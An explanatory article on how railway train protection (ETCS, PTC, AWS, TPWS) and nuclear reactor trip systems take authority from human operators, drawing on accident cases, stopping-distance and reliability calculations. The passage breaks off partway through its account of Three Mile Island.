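# When automation should override human operators: train protection, reactor trips and disabled safeguards

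## How a machine takes authority from an operator

A protection system is equipment that monitors a few limits in a hazardous process and forces the process into a safe state when it crosses one. Railways, nuclear plants, chemical works and lifts all have them. The system acts regardless of what the person in charge wants, so installing one also settles who has *authority*. Authority is the power to decide on an action and carry it out, including the power to stop or reverse what another party has started. Train drivers and reactor operators have that authority almost all of the time, but each loses it at a definite point.

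### A red signal and a power limit

Take a train approaching a red signal under the European Train Control System (ETCS), which follows the train's position and speed and can command its brakes. Several times a second, according to the European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), the on-board computer works out how far the train would run if the emergency brake came on now. On level track the core of the sum is

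d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the time the brake takes to build up its force, and a the deceleration it then gives. With round figures chosen for illustration, a train at 40 metres per second (144 km/h) with a build-up time of 3 seconds and a deceleration of 0.8 m/s² needs 120 + 1,000 = 1,120 metres. ETCS makes the sum more pessimistic. It assumes that any acceleration continues while the brake builds up, allows for error in the measured speed, corrects for the slope of the track, and counts only on a guaranteed deceleration, which includes a margin for worn parts and wet rails.

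The driver has several chances to slow the train before that distance runs out. The display first prompts the driver to brake, early enough for ordinary braking to suffice. If the train then exceeds the permitted speed, a warning sounds. Some trains next apply the ordinary service brake automatically, which causes less wear on the wheels and track than an emergency stop. If the train still reaches the emergency brake intervention limit, the computer commands the emergency brake, and the driver cannot keep the train running without disabling the equipment.

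The machine takes over while the signal is still well ahead, based on a prediction. Some older systems react only after the train has passed the red signal, and the European Railway Agency likens them to a parachute that opens too close to the ground. Even when a system reacts promptly, the train travels some distance before the brakes apply. For the older American train stop and train control systems, eCFR's *Part 236*, the federal rules on signals and train control, allows up to eight seconds between the on-board equipment detecting a more restrictive signal and the brakes starting to apply. At 79 miles per hour a train covers about 280 metres in that time, and the rules require railways to allow for this when spacing their signals.

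Suppose a reactor is running at full power, and its designers have set a limit somewhat above that level. Power starts to climb, perhaps because a control rod (a rod of neutron-absorbing material that slows the chain reaction) has moved too far out of the core. An alarm sounds, and the operators can still look for the cause, push rods back in, or decide to wait. Once the measured power exceeds the limit, the protection system inserts the rods and shuts down the chain reaction. In this simplest case, the system compares a measurement with a fixed number, without predicting anything or taking account of the operators' opinion of the measurement.

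A *trip* is an automatic or manual action that shuts a process down when it has crossed a limit. A reactor trip is also called a *scram*. The counterpart on American railways is the *penalty brake*, which the protection system applies and the driver cannot release at once. A trip is *spurious* if the instrument was wrong and there was no real danger.

A trip is useful only if it leads to a *safe state*, a condition in which people can leave the process without further harm. A stopped train is usually in a safe state, but this depends on where it stops. The ETCS display has symbols for areas where a train should not stop and for designated stopping areas in tunnels. A tripped reactor stays safe only while something cools it, because its fuel keeps giving off heat long after the chain reaction has ended.

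### Control, protection, reset and bypass

The *control system* keeps a process running as intended in normal operation, and engineers try to keep it separate from the protection system. ETCS shows the division clearly because a train can also drive itself. The European Railway Agency's *ETCS control elements (CNT)*, a chapter of its handbook for drivers, describes an automatic train operation unit that follows a timetable, works the traction and brakes, stops accurately at platforms and opens doors. The handbook classes these as non-safety functions. ETCS, not the unit, commands the emergency brake, and it enforces the same speed and distance limits whether a person or the unit is driving. A protection system can therefore overrule another machine as well as a human operator.

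The same distinction applies in nuclear practice. Guidance from the NRC, the United States nuclear regulator, lists the control system and the protection system of a non-power reactor as separate subsystems. They are separated because, if a single faulty instrument fed both and read low, the control system would raise power to correct the apparent shortfall, and the protection system would not detect the excess power because it relied on the same false reading.

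Resetting a protection and bypassing it look alike from the operator's seat, since each gets a stopped process moving again. A *reset* deliberately returns control to the operator after a protection has acted, and leaves the protection in working order. A *bypass* deliberately disables a protection; railway staff also call it a cut-out or isolation. After a penalty brake, the equipment continues to supervise a driver who resets it, but not one who cuts it out. Bypassing one of the reactor's power trips likewise removes that trip, however good the reason. Positive train control (PTC) is the American system that brakes a train automatically to prevent specified kinds of collision, overspeed and incursion. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Information Guide on Positive Train Control* (2022) explains that when PTC is disabled, it cannot start the brakes to prevent any of them.

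### Fail-safe design

Protection has to work on the day a wire breaks. Designers therefore arrange the equipment so that the loss of power or signal itself produces the protective action, which is what they mean by *fail-safe*. eCFR requires this of nearly every train control circuit that affects safety, under the name of the closed circuit principle: current flows while all is well, and any interruption puts the equipment into its most restrictive condition. (The rule exempts the trackside equipment of one older type, the intermittent automatic train stop.)

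Track circuits, train brakes and many reactor trip systems are designed to default to the safe state when they lose current or air pressure. A track circuit detects trains by running a current through the rails to a relay, and the signal can show "proceed" only while the relay has current. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles short the rails together, the relay loses current, and the signal behind the train goes red. A broken rail or a dead battery has the same effect. Train brakes apply when air pressure drops in a pipe running the length of the train, so a burst hose stops the train. In many pressurised-water reactors, electromagnetic latches hold the control rods above the core. A trip cuts the current and the rods fall in under their own weight, as they would in a power cut.

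The same principle applies to the driver. The American rules require a continuous train stop or train control system to apply the brakes when the driver fails to acknowledge or obey a restrictive signal. The train therefore brakes without anyone intervening if the driver falls ill, just as it does if a circuit loses power.

A fail-safe circuit protects only against failures that have the same effect as interrupting the current. Rust or sand on the rails can insulate the wheels, so that the current keeps flowing even though a train is there. Most PTC systems rely on the signal system to detect trains. FRA warns that when detection fails this way, the signal behind the undetected train may show proceed, and a second train could run into the first even if its own PTC is working properly. Fail-safe design also causes spurious trips, because a loose connector stops a train that is in no danger.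 Reactor designers reduce these by requiring several instruments to detect a problem before the reactor trips.

### Advice, warning, soft protection, hard protection

Several arrangements lie between leaving everything to the operator and taking the controls away. With *advice only*, the machine supplies information, such as the permitted speed that ETCS displays, and the operator does the rest. A *warning* signals that the operator needs to act now, but it does not affect the process. *Soft protection* acts on the process and resists the operator, who can still override it with deliberate extra effort. The operator cannot override *hard protection* while it acts.

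Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, illustrate the difference between soft and hard protection with a motorist who begins to change lanes in front of a faster car. Under soft protection, the steering wheel stiffens, but the motorist can still force it round. Under hard protection, the car ignores the steering input for a while. In their model, hard protection prevents the crash whenever the computer detects the manoeuvre and recognises the danger. A warning or a stiff wheel works only if the motorist also gives up the manoeuvre, so neither can prevent the crash more often than hard protection. All three are equally likely to be triggered when the computer mistakes a safe gap for a dangerous one, but hard protection then has the worst effect because it blocks the lane change. A stiff wheel only makes the motorist push harder, and a warning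 only makes an annoying noise.

Railways use soft arrangements as well. If a driver enters train data outside the expected operating range, the ETCS touch screen accepts the data only after the driver holds the confirming button down for two seconds. Some older American train stops have an acknowledging device that lets the driver *forestall* the automatic brake, or prevent it from coming on. On the intermittent type, the driver has at most 30 seconds to do this. Forestalling shows that the driver is awake and has noticed the signal, but not that the driver will stop.

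Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a ten-level scale of automation, running from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Advice and warnings belong in the lower part of the scale. Soft protection belongs near the middle, because the person can still veto what the machine does, and hard protection belongs near the top, though only with respect to the limit it guards. Sheridan and Verplank proposed the scale in response to the notion that a system is either automated or not, and they did not intend it as a guide to which level designers should choose, as *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out.

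A single train can move along most of that scale in a minute. The driver has a display and full authority while the train is far from the signal, but can no longer decide whether it brakes once it reaches the intervention limit.

### Stopping and starting again

Either the operator or the machine can have the power to stop something, and either can have the power to start it. All four combinations occur in practice.

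| | A person may stop it | A machine may stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person may start it** | Driving by lineside signals alone | Driving under ETCS or PTC; raising reactor power below a trip limit |
| **A machine may start it** | Automatic emergency braking that a motorist can cancel | Automatic train braking that ends without a reset once its cause has gone |

In practice, either the operator or the protection system can usually stop the process alone. The American rules forbid train control equipment from interfering with the driver's use of the brake valve, and reactor operators can trip the reactor by hand. The process therefore runs only while both the operator and the protection system allow it.

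Either the machine or the operator can usually stop the process, but only a deliberate human act restarts it. Overspeed disappears because the brakes are on, and high reactor power disappears because the rods are in, so a machine that restarted the process whenever readings returned to normal might bring the same problem back. ETCS has separate symbols for a trip, the driver's acknowledgement of it and the state that follows. Where an American system uses a reset device, the eCFR requires either that the brakes stay on until the train has stopped or that the driver be unable to operate the device without leaving the normal driving position, so the driver cannot cancel the brake by reflex.

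This arrangement is common but not universal. The same American rule also allows the brakes to release without a reset device once the train has slowed to a set speed or the cause of the braking no longer affects it. The asymmetry also depends on the assumption that a needless stop does less harm than a needless restart. That is usually true for trains, but less certain for a process that cannot easily reach a safe state.

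### Three positions

One view is that the machine should have final authority within a few limits that engineers have set in advance, because an operator's late or mistaken response would come exactly when the limit matters. The opposing view, which Inagaki and Sheridan report as the usual claim of human-centred automation, is that "the human must have final authority over the automation", because the person is responsible for the result and may see what the designers did not foresee. Inagaki and Sheridan defend a middle position, in which authority should pass to whichever party is better placed at the moment and the person can often take it back.

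Their supporters disagree about who, if anyone, may switch a protection off. They also disagree about whether a machine can be trusted to judge a situation correctly and respond without making it worse.

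## The case for train brakes that the driver cannot refuse

Railways offer the best case for letting a machine override its operator. Drivers miss signals for ordinary reasons, such as a text message, a radio call, low sun or a mistaken idea of where the train is. Around 2001, trains in Britain passed red signals without permission more than 500 times a year, down from an earlier 771, according to Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*. Few of these incidents ended in a collision, but there were too many to blame on a few careless drivers.

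Engineers also know the limits in advance. A signal stands in a fixed place and a curve usually has the same speed limit every day, so they can calculate beforehand where a train of a given weight has to start braking. Drivers rarely see anything from the cab that would justify passing a red signal. If the signal has failed, the driver can stop and ask for permission to pass it. Stopping needlessly makes the train late, but failing to stop when necessary can put it in the path of another train.

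None of this proves that a machine must apply the brake, since a railway could instead sound a warning and trust the driver to act on it. Many railways relied on something close to this for much of the twentieth century.

### Warnings that the driver can cancel

Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) works much like the forestalling device on older American train stops. Magnets in the track before a signal set off a bell in the cab if the signal is green, and a horn if it shows caution or stop. The train brakes unless the driver presses a button within two or three seconds of the horn. Pressing the button stops the horn, displays a black and yellow disc as a reminder, and lets the train carry on.

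As with forestalling, pressing the button does not show that the driver will stop. The horn also sounds the same for a caution signal as for a red one. A driver following another train on a busy line may meet one caution signal after another, press the button each time and correctly continue. At a red signal, the driver must press the same button but then stop.

On 5 October 1999, at Ladbroke Grove in west London, a local train that had just left Paddington passed a red signal and ran almost head-on into an arriving high-speed train. Thirty-one people died, including the local train's driver, who had qualified about two weeks earlier. He had acknowledged the AWS warning for the signal, but nobody could ask him what he had seen. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought it likely that poor visibility of the signal and bright low sun had led the driver to believe he could proceed.

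Drivers had already passed the same signal at red eight times in about six years. That history supports the claim that competent people make this mistake, but it also shows that the railway could have made it less likely by improving the signal. An enforced brake would very probably have stopped the train in the several hundred metres between the signal and the point of collision, although it would not have made the signal easier to read.

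### What Britain paid for

Britain was already preparing to install a device that would have applied such a brake. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) uses transmitter loops laid in the track, which are live only while the signal is red. If a train passes over the loops at the signal while they are live, TPWS applies the emergency brake, whatever the driver does. Many signals have a second set of loops further back, where on-board equipment times the train from one loop to the next. If the timer is set to one second and the loops are 18 metres apart, any train moving faster than 18 metres per second (40 mph) will brake. The driver cannot release the brake for about a minute.

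TPWS checks a train only where there are loops. A driver can cross the speed check slowly and then accelerate towards the signal, and a very fast train may not stop before it reaches the danger beyond the signal. Full automatic train protection (ATP), whose modern European form is ETCS, supervises the speed all the way to the signal, but it costs far more because it needs more equipment on both the track and the trains.

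| System | What triggers the brake | What the driver can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Older American intermittent train stop | A restrictive signal that the driver has not acknowledged | Acknowledge in time and continue |
| AWS | A horn that the driver has not acknowledged | Press the button and continue |
| TPWS | Passing a red signal, or approaching it too fast at a set of loops | Nothing for about a minute |
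| PTC | A predicted breach of a limit on an equipped line | Brake before it intervenes; afterwards, wait for the train to stop |

Lord Cullen considered the choice between these systems in a joint inquiry with Professor John Uff, who had led the inquiry into an earlier collision at Southall. When they reported in March 2001, they saw weaknesses in TPWS but thought its installation should continue, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Rail inquiry*. In a written answer in Hansard that July, a transport minister said the inquiry had endorsed fitting TPWS across the network by the end of 2003 and had set out a programme for ETCS on high-speed and other main lines. Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reports that the inquiry also called for regulations requiring full automatic protection by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h.

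The inquiry thus recommended the cheaper system at once and the more thorough one later. But TPWS already provides most of the benefit that could justify ETCS. Another ministerial answer, in Hansard (2002), gives the rail industry's estimate that TPWS should remove over 80 per cent of the risk that ATP could prevent. If ATP would avoid 100 deaths over a long period, TPWS would avoid at least 80 of them, and the whole extra cost of ATP would have to be justified by the remaining 20 or fewer. The estimate deserves some caution because it came from the industry that would have to install whichever system the government chose.

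Economists who reviewed the plans on behalf of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) concluded, in HSE's *Train Protection*, that it would not be appropriate to keep to the inquiry's timetable. They also thought the industry team's economic analysis seriously overstated some important effects and understated others. Looking back, the rail regulator, ORR, took much the same view of the timetable. It said TPWS had cut the risk from trains passing red signals so "dramatically" that fitting ETCS purely as train protection was not reasonably practicable.

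The case for these brakes depends partly on how one values a rare disaster. A railway may go years without a fatal collision and then have one that kills 31 people, but the average number of deaths per year is still small. Riddington, Beck and Cowie argue in *Evaluating train protection systems*, which grew out of work for the joint inquiry, that a single expected value is not the best way to assess such a risk.

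TPWS still offers limited protection against overspeeding. Britain's *Train Protection Strategy* (August 2024) calls for improvements to address this, because it will take decades to finish installing ETCS. British experience therefore strongly supports a brake that the driver cannot refuse, but gives much weaker support to buying the most complete version for safety alone.

### How positive train control stops a train

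The United States went further on its busiest lines. The Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008 requires PTC on the main lines of the largest freight railways that carry heavy traffic and certain toxic materials, and on main lines with regular passenger services. The law names four kinds of accident that the system must be designed to prevent, which the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* lists as

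- collisions between trains,
- derailments caused by excessive speed,
- trains entering an established work zone without permission, and
- trains running through a switch (a set of points) left in the wrong position.

On the type of PTC that most freight railways use, the locomotive computer finds the train's position from satellite signals and the rotation of the wheels. It then looks up the gradients, curves, signals, switches and permanent speed limits ahead in an on-board track database. Radios beside the track send it the current state of the signals and switches. The railway's central computers supply information that changes from day to day, including temporary speed restrictions, work zones, and the train's weight and length. On some passenger lines, including Amtrak's Northeast Corridor, trains instead get much of this information from transponders between the rails and coded currents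 in the rails.

The computer uses these data to continuously calculate a braking curve, the highest speed at each point from which the train can still stop or slow down in time. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) describes how the system enforces this curve. The driver, called the engineer on American railways, first gets a warning, with time to brake normally. If the engineer does not respond within the safety margin, the system imposes a penalty brake at the strength of a normal service application. If that is not enough, it can make an emergency application. The engineer cannot cancel either one, and the train must stop completely before anyone can release the brakes.

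That last condition is stricter than in some older American systems, which may release the brakes once the train has slowed enough. Under PTC the train must stop completely before the crew can move it again, which gives them a chance to find out why it stopped.

The Association of American Railroads, the industry body, says PTC does not prevent accidents caused by track or equipment failures, improper movements by road vehicles at level crossings, trespassing, or certain types of operator error. PTC also covers only part of the network. It was governing trains on nearly 59,000 route miles when the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) proposed changes to its rules. Rush and Moscoso (2026), in *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress*, put the 57,536 miles equipped by the end of 2020 at just over 40 per cent of the American network, though these include the main freight corridors.

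### Why a warning has to come so early

A heavy freight train shows why the timing matters so much. Suppose that it is travelling at 50 mph (22.4 metres per second) on level track and slows at 0.15 m/s² once the brakes take hold. Both values are illustrative. Ignoring the time the brakes need to build up, it stops in

d = v²/2a = 22.35² / (2 × 0.15) ≈ 1,670 metres

or about 1.67 km, and takes about two and a half minutes to do so. On a curving line the engineer will often have to start braking before the signal comes into view.

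With PTC, the warning can come shortly before that point. A warning 15 seconds ahead sounds about 335 metres before it, or 2 km from the signal. It does not matter much whether 15 seconds is enough for every engineer, because the brake comes on if the engineer does nothing.

A system that only warns cannot stop a train if the engineer never responds, and it has to sound early enough for the slowest response its designers want to allow for. If that response takes a minute, the train travels another 1.34 km before it starts to brake, so the warning has to sound 3 km from the signal. On every approach, an alert engineer would then hear the warning well before needing to brake, and might come to cancel it by habit, as drivers do with the AWS horn. A later warning would be less annoying but would leave less room for error. In this example, an engineer who starts braking 30 seconds too late passes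 the signal at about 32 mph.

Enforcement also has to be cautious, so PTC, like ETCS, allows for brakes that work worse than expected. If this train could slow at 0.20 m/s², it would stop in 1.25 km, and PTC would intervene about 400 metres earlier than necessary. Careful engineers would then have to brake earlier than they otherwise would. In *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study*, Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026) accept that PTC has safety benefits but find that it can significantly disrupt railway operations when it stops or slows trains unnecessarily.

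### Chatsworth, Philadelphia and DuPont

The 2008 law followed a collision at Chatsworth, California, on 12 September of that year. A Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on, each moving at roughly 40 mph. The impact drove the commuter locomotive about 52 feet (16 metres) into the coach behind it. Twenty-five people died, including the Metrolink engineer, and emergency services took 102 injured passengers to hospital. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the engineer had been sending text messages. The NTSB's *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 with Union Pacific Train LOF65-12* names the lack of PTC as a contributing cause and concludes that PTC would have stopped the commuter train short of the signal.

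The derailment of Amtrak train 188 in Philadelphia on 12 May 2015 is harder to treat as a problem for discipline rather than engineering than Chatsworth, where the engineer broke the rules by texting at the controls. The Amtrak train entered a curve with a 50 mph limit at 106 mph. Eight people died and 185 others went to hospital, according to the NTSB's *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 188* (2016). Shortly before, the engineer had been listening to radio reports that rocks had hit other trains nearby. WHYY's report on the NTSB's findings explains that he lost track of where he was and accelerated, believing he had reached a long straight stretch.

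Paying attention to the radio is part of an engineer's job. This engineer did brake, as a warning system would have prompted him to, but too late. He applied the emergency brake as the train entered the curve, and it derailed seconds afterwards. The NTSB's chairman, Christopher Hart, said that PTC on that stretch would have prevented the accident. Occupational Health & Safety's *Engineer's Distraction, Lack of Positive Train Control Technology Cited in Amtrak Crash* (2016) quotes him as saying that "every person, no matter how conscientious and skilled, is fallible", and that the technology's purpose is to back people up.

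On 18 December 2017 another Amtrak train derailed near DuPont, Washington, on its first run over a new route. It took a curve with a 30 mph limit at 78 mph and fell partly onto a motorway. NPR's *Deadly 2017 Amtrak wreck could have been prevented, feds conclude* reports that three people on the train died, and that 57 others on board and eight people in road vehicles were injured. If a passenger train can brake at 0.5 m/s², again an illustrative figure, it needs about 1 km to slow from 78 to 30 mph. The engineer therefore had to know about the curve well before reaching it, on a line new to the service.

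PTC equipment was installed at DuPont but was not yet operating. Fortune (2018) reported the NTSB's preliminary finding that a working system would have alerted the engineer to slow down and applied the brakes if he did not. Congress had originally required PTC by the end of 2015, then extended the deadline, in some cases to the end of 2020.

These claims about what would have happened are fairly secure, though such claims are often weak evidence. In all three accidents, PTC would only have had to compare the train's speed with a known limit and brake early enough. The two curves had fixed speed limits that engineers could enter in a database, and the signal at Chatsworth was red.

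### Counting the accidents that did not happen

From 1969 to 2019 the NTSB investigated 154 accidents that it believes PTC could have prevented. They killed 305 people and injured 6,883, according to a board member quoted in Trains magazine. That is about six deaths a year, few for a system with tens of thousands of miles of track, which helps to explain why British economists were so doubtful about full protection. The true toll was probably higher, because the total covers only the accidents that the NTSB chose to investigate.

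Now that PTC is running, the more useful figure would be how often it has to step in. Railways have to report this to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) every quarter. The reporting form, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Report of Positive Train Control (PTC) System Performance*, has one code for every enforcement by the system and another for instances in which "it is reasonable to assume" that PTC prevented an accident or incident. The railway also reports how many miles its trains ran under PTC, so that FRA can work out rates. (The same form covers failures and cut-outs, which belong to the later question of what happens while protection is off.)

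Railways judge for themselves whether PTC prevented an accident, and the form gives no test for what is reasonable. Some cases must be easy, such as a train that PTC stopped just short of a switch set against it while the engineer did nothing. But PTC may also stop a train a few seconds before its engineer would have braked, or short of a red signal with nothing beyond it, and railways might differ on whether to count those as prevented accidents. FRA's earlier regulation required railways to report instances in which PTC had actually prevented an accident, while the words "reasonable to assume" come from a later statute. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) repealed the earlier reporting requirement as redundant.

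In the Federal Register notice *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024), FRA decided to keep the reports quarterly and said the figures help it evaluate PTC's effect on safety. The notice gave no totals for enforcements or prevented accidents. Without those totals, the evidence that PTC saves lives comes mainly from accidents that happened where PTC was not in use.

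Even so, it is possible to say roughly what the counts would need to show. Let D be the average cost of an enforcement that prevented nothing, and H the average cost of an accident. Leaving aside the price of the equipment, stopping trains is worthwhile if the share of enforcements that prevent an accident is greater than

D / (D + H)

The NTSB put the damage at Chatsworth at more than $12 million, not counting deaths and injuries. If a needless stop costs $10,000, an illustrative figure, enforcement pays for itself as long as it prevents one such accident in about every 1,200 interventions. Counting the 25 deaths would justify many more needless stops. Critics worry that enforcement changes the way people drive, and this calculation leaves out any such effect.

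### Do drivers come to rely on it?

A driver who knows the train will brake by itself may pay less attention. The best recent evidence is the Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026), issued in September, which lists seven collisions between February 2024 and May 2026 and warns that some crews are relying too heavily on positive train control (PTC).

All seven appear to involve failures to obey restricted speed or the signals connected with it. American railways use restricted speed where there may be something on the track ahead, for example when one train follows another into an occupied section. The train must be able to stop within half the distance the driver can see, and it must not exceed 20 mph. FRA regards the stopping requirement as controlling and 20 mph as only an upper limit.

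In many configurations, PTC has a Restricted Mode that enforces only the upper limit. FRA's investigations and field observations indicate that some crews treat that limit as the whole rule. At the freight train's deceleration of 0.15 m/s², stopping from 20 mph takes about 270 metres, so the driver would need to see more than 530 metres of clear track. On a bend where the view is only 200 metres, the train has to be able to stop in 100 metres, which limits it to about 12 mph, but PTC would let it continue at 20.

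PTC cannot close that gap in Restricted Mode because it lacks the necessary information. FRA warns that PTC in this mode does not detect standing equipment or misaligned switches and provides no visual safeguard. The enforced limit does not adjust for fog, darkness or a bend in the track, which shorten the driver's view, or for wet leaves or frost on the rails, which lengthen the stopping distance.

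The trains in the seven collisions hit something at speeds between 12 and 30 mph. Five were at 20 mph or below, so a 20 mph cap alone would not have prevented the impact, although some may have been braking from a higher speed. The other two were over the limit, at 27 and 30 mph, which is hard to explain as reliance on the cap. FRA does not identify which of the seven trains were in Restricted Mode. One collision injured passengers and crew, and vehicles derailed in most of the others.

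This evidence is only suggestive. FRA describes its findings as preliminary and attributes the collisions to a combination of factors, including distraction, poor train handling and reliance on PTC. It gives no collision rate per mile or per movement at restricted speed, and no comparison with the years before PTC or with lines that lack it. Seven collisions in a little over two years could therefore be an increase, a decrease or no change.

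It is still plausible that some crews rely on the cap, and FRA is in a good position to notice. But a warning would not remove the problem, since drivers can also get used to cancelling warnings. Letting drivers override the penalty brake would not help either, because PTC intervenes too little in Restricted Mode. Better enforcement might help, and *Restricted Speed Enforcement for Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) came out of a research project on it that ran from 2017 to 2020. Enforcement is difficult because the safe speed depends on how far the driver can see, which nobody can enter in a track database beforehand.

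FRA therefore recommends no changes to PTC and focuses on the crews. It wants railways to teach restricted speed in terms of stopping distance and to run more tests on trains following others into occupied track. It also wants crew members who are unsure what lies ahead to slow down or stop until they know.

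## The case for reactor trips that the operator cannot hold back

Most of the train drivers who passed red signals had failed to notice something, but reactor operators can notice every reading and still misunderstand the plant. They cannot look into a running core, so they have to infer its condition from instruments. This takes time, and some faults leave them almost none. An operator who infers wrongly may also switch off the equipment that is keeping the fuel cool. Operators did this at Three Mile Island in 1979, and it destroyed the reactor.

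In a pressurised water reactor, pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling. If the pumps lose power, the flow drops within seconds while the fuel is still producing nearly full heat. Steam can then blanket the fuel rods, causing their metal cladding to overheat. Even a good operator would probably need more than the few seconds available to hear the alarm, work out which of several faults had set it off and choose a response.

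Some faults are too quick for the trip as well. If the housing of a control rod breaks, the pressure in the reactor can shoot the rod out of the core in about a tenth of a second. As the fuel heats up, it absorbs more neutrons without splitting, which limits the surge in power before the trip ends the chain reaction. American rules have long required designers to analyse this accident. The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let them put forward a different accident to analyse instead.

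### From the sensor to the rods

Suppose power begins to climb more slowly. Four sets of neutron detectors outside the reactor vessel measure the power, and each feeds a channel with its own wiring and power supply. Each channel compares its reading with a *set point*, the value at which it signals for a trip. On many Westinghouse-designed reactors the set point is 109 per cent of full power, while the safety calculations assume that the trip comes only at 118 per cent. The gap allows for instrument errors, much as ETCS allows for errors in a train's measured speed.

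Two sets of logic equipment each receive the signals from all four channels. When at least two channels signal a trip, each set cuts the voltage that holds its own circuit breaker closed. The two breakers are in series on the line that powers the rod latches, so opening either one cuts the current and lets the rods fall. For a high-power trip, the whole sequence takes roughly three seconds. Operators can also open the same breakers with a trip switch.

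Besides dropping the rods, the protection system sends signals that start emergency equipment in a serious accident, including *safety injection*, which pumps extra water into the reactor (NRC, *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018*, 2025). The pumps may have to run for hours, which gives operators time to interfere with them, whereas the rods finish falling before anyone could.

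### Two votes out of four

Engineers call the comparison between channels voting, and the number of votes they require is a compromise. Suppose that each channel has a probability of 0.01 of failing to act when there is real danger, and a probability of 0.01 of acting spuriously in any one month. Suppose also that the channels fail independently. A two-out-of-four system then fails to trip only if three or four channels fail, which has a probability of

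4(0.01)³(0.99) + (0.01)⁴ ≈ 0.000004

or about 4 in a million. It trips spuriously if two or more channels act for no reason, which has a probability of

6(0.01)²(0.99)² + 4(0.01)³(0.99) + (0.01)⁴ ≈ 0.0006

or about 6 in 10,000. The same method gives the figures for other arrangements.

| Votes required | Fails to trip when needed | Trips spuriously in a month |
|---|---|---|
| One out of four | 1 in 100 million | 394 in 10,000 |
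| Two out of four | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |
| Three out of four | 6 in 10,000 | 4 in a million |
| Two out of three | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

One-out-of-four voting almost never misses a real danger, but it shuts the reactor down needlessly about once every two years, compared with about once in 140 years for two-out-of-four voting. These figures cover a single kind of measurement. A reactor trips on many, including pressure, temperature and water level, so a plant that let any one channel trip it would spend much of its time restarting. The fourth channel also makes testing easier, because technicians can take one channel out of service and the remaining three can still trip the reactor on two votes, with the reliability shown in the last row.

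The very small numbers depend on the assumption that the channels fail independently, which is rarely quite true. One technician may calibrate all four wrongly, or they may all run the same faulty software. Suppose one channel failure in a hundred comes from a cause that disables all four at once. That adds 100 in a million to the chance of failing to trip, so two-out-of-four voting now fails about 104 times in a million instead of 4. One-out-of-four fails about 100 times in a million, which is hardly any better. Shared causes can defeat the breakers too. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, both failed to open, which NRC's *Issue 75* attributes to excessive wear from improper maintenance.

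Adding channels therefore helps only up to a point, after which designers do better to make the channels different from one another. In its 2025 notice, the NRC proposes to adopt the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, the main American standard for reactor safety systems. That edition has a clause on common-cause failure that the 1991 edition lacks. Only the clause's first sentence, which requires designers to address shared causes that could degrade or defeat a safety function, would bind licensees. The NRC treats the rest as guidance, partly because its own policy allows more ways of dealing with the problem than the clause describes.

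### The heat that remains

The heat that a tripped reactor keeps giving off comes from the radioactive decay of the products of earlier fissions. A common approximation for this *decay heat*, as a fraction of the reactor's earlier power, is

P/P₀ ≈ 0.066 [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where t is the time in seconds since the trip and T is the time in seconds for which the reactor had been running. Take a reactor that has produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year. By this formula it still produces about 81 megawatts a minute after the trip, 32 megawatts after an hour and 14 megawatts after a day. At atmospheric pressure, 32 megawatts can boil away about 50 tonnes of water an hour.

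Decay heat makes it harder to define what it means for automation to override the operator. Operators almost never have a good reason to stop the control rods from falling, but they sometimes have a good reason to stop an emergency pump. A pump that keeps running can fill the reactor's cooling system completely and force water out through its relief valves. It can also chill a hot steel vessel that is under high pressure, which may make a crack grow. Either a person or a piece of equipment therefore has to determine when the reactor has enough water.

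### What the rules reserve for the machine

IEEE 603 requires a protective action to run to completion once equipment or a person has started it. Operators therefore cannot stop a trip halfway, even if a reading has improved, and they must deliberately reset the system to return it to normal, as is usual on trains. As of December 2025, the NRC's rules required the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 for applications filed since May 1999, while many older plants could follow an earlier standard, IEEE 279.

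For safety injection, completion means only that the pumps start and the valves open as designed, and the standard expressly allows operators to intervene deliberately afterwards. Engineers have also disagreed about automatic termination, such as a valve that closes by itself once a tank is full. Heil (1986), in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action*, describes how people voting on the 1980 edition questioned whether the requirement for a deliberate operator action ruled it out. The committee changed the text to clarify this.

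Operators can also start protective actions themselves. *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, a guide from the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, recommends that manual initiation depend on as little equipment as possible. Operators should not have to rely on the automatic logic if it has failed. The guide also recommends that a manually started action go to completion.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) comes closest to stating who should prevail. Requirement 61 of its *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* calls for a protection system that prevents operators from compromising protection but does not counteract their correct actions in an accident. This is difficult to design because a pump receives the same "stop" command whether or not the operator has understood the accident. The designer needs a measurement that shows whether stopping the pump is safe,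 and in 1979 operators did not have a clear one.

### Three Mile Island

The pumps feeding water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania stopped at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The reactor's cooling water then lost less heat, so its temperature and pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let some of it out. About eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor tripped, as designed. The relief valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water.

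When the valve's indicator light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve had an electrical command to open. About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute.

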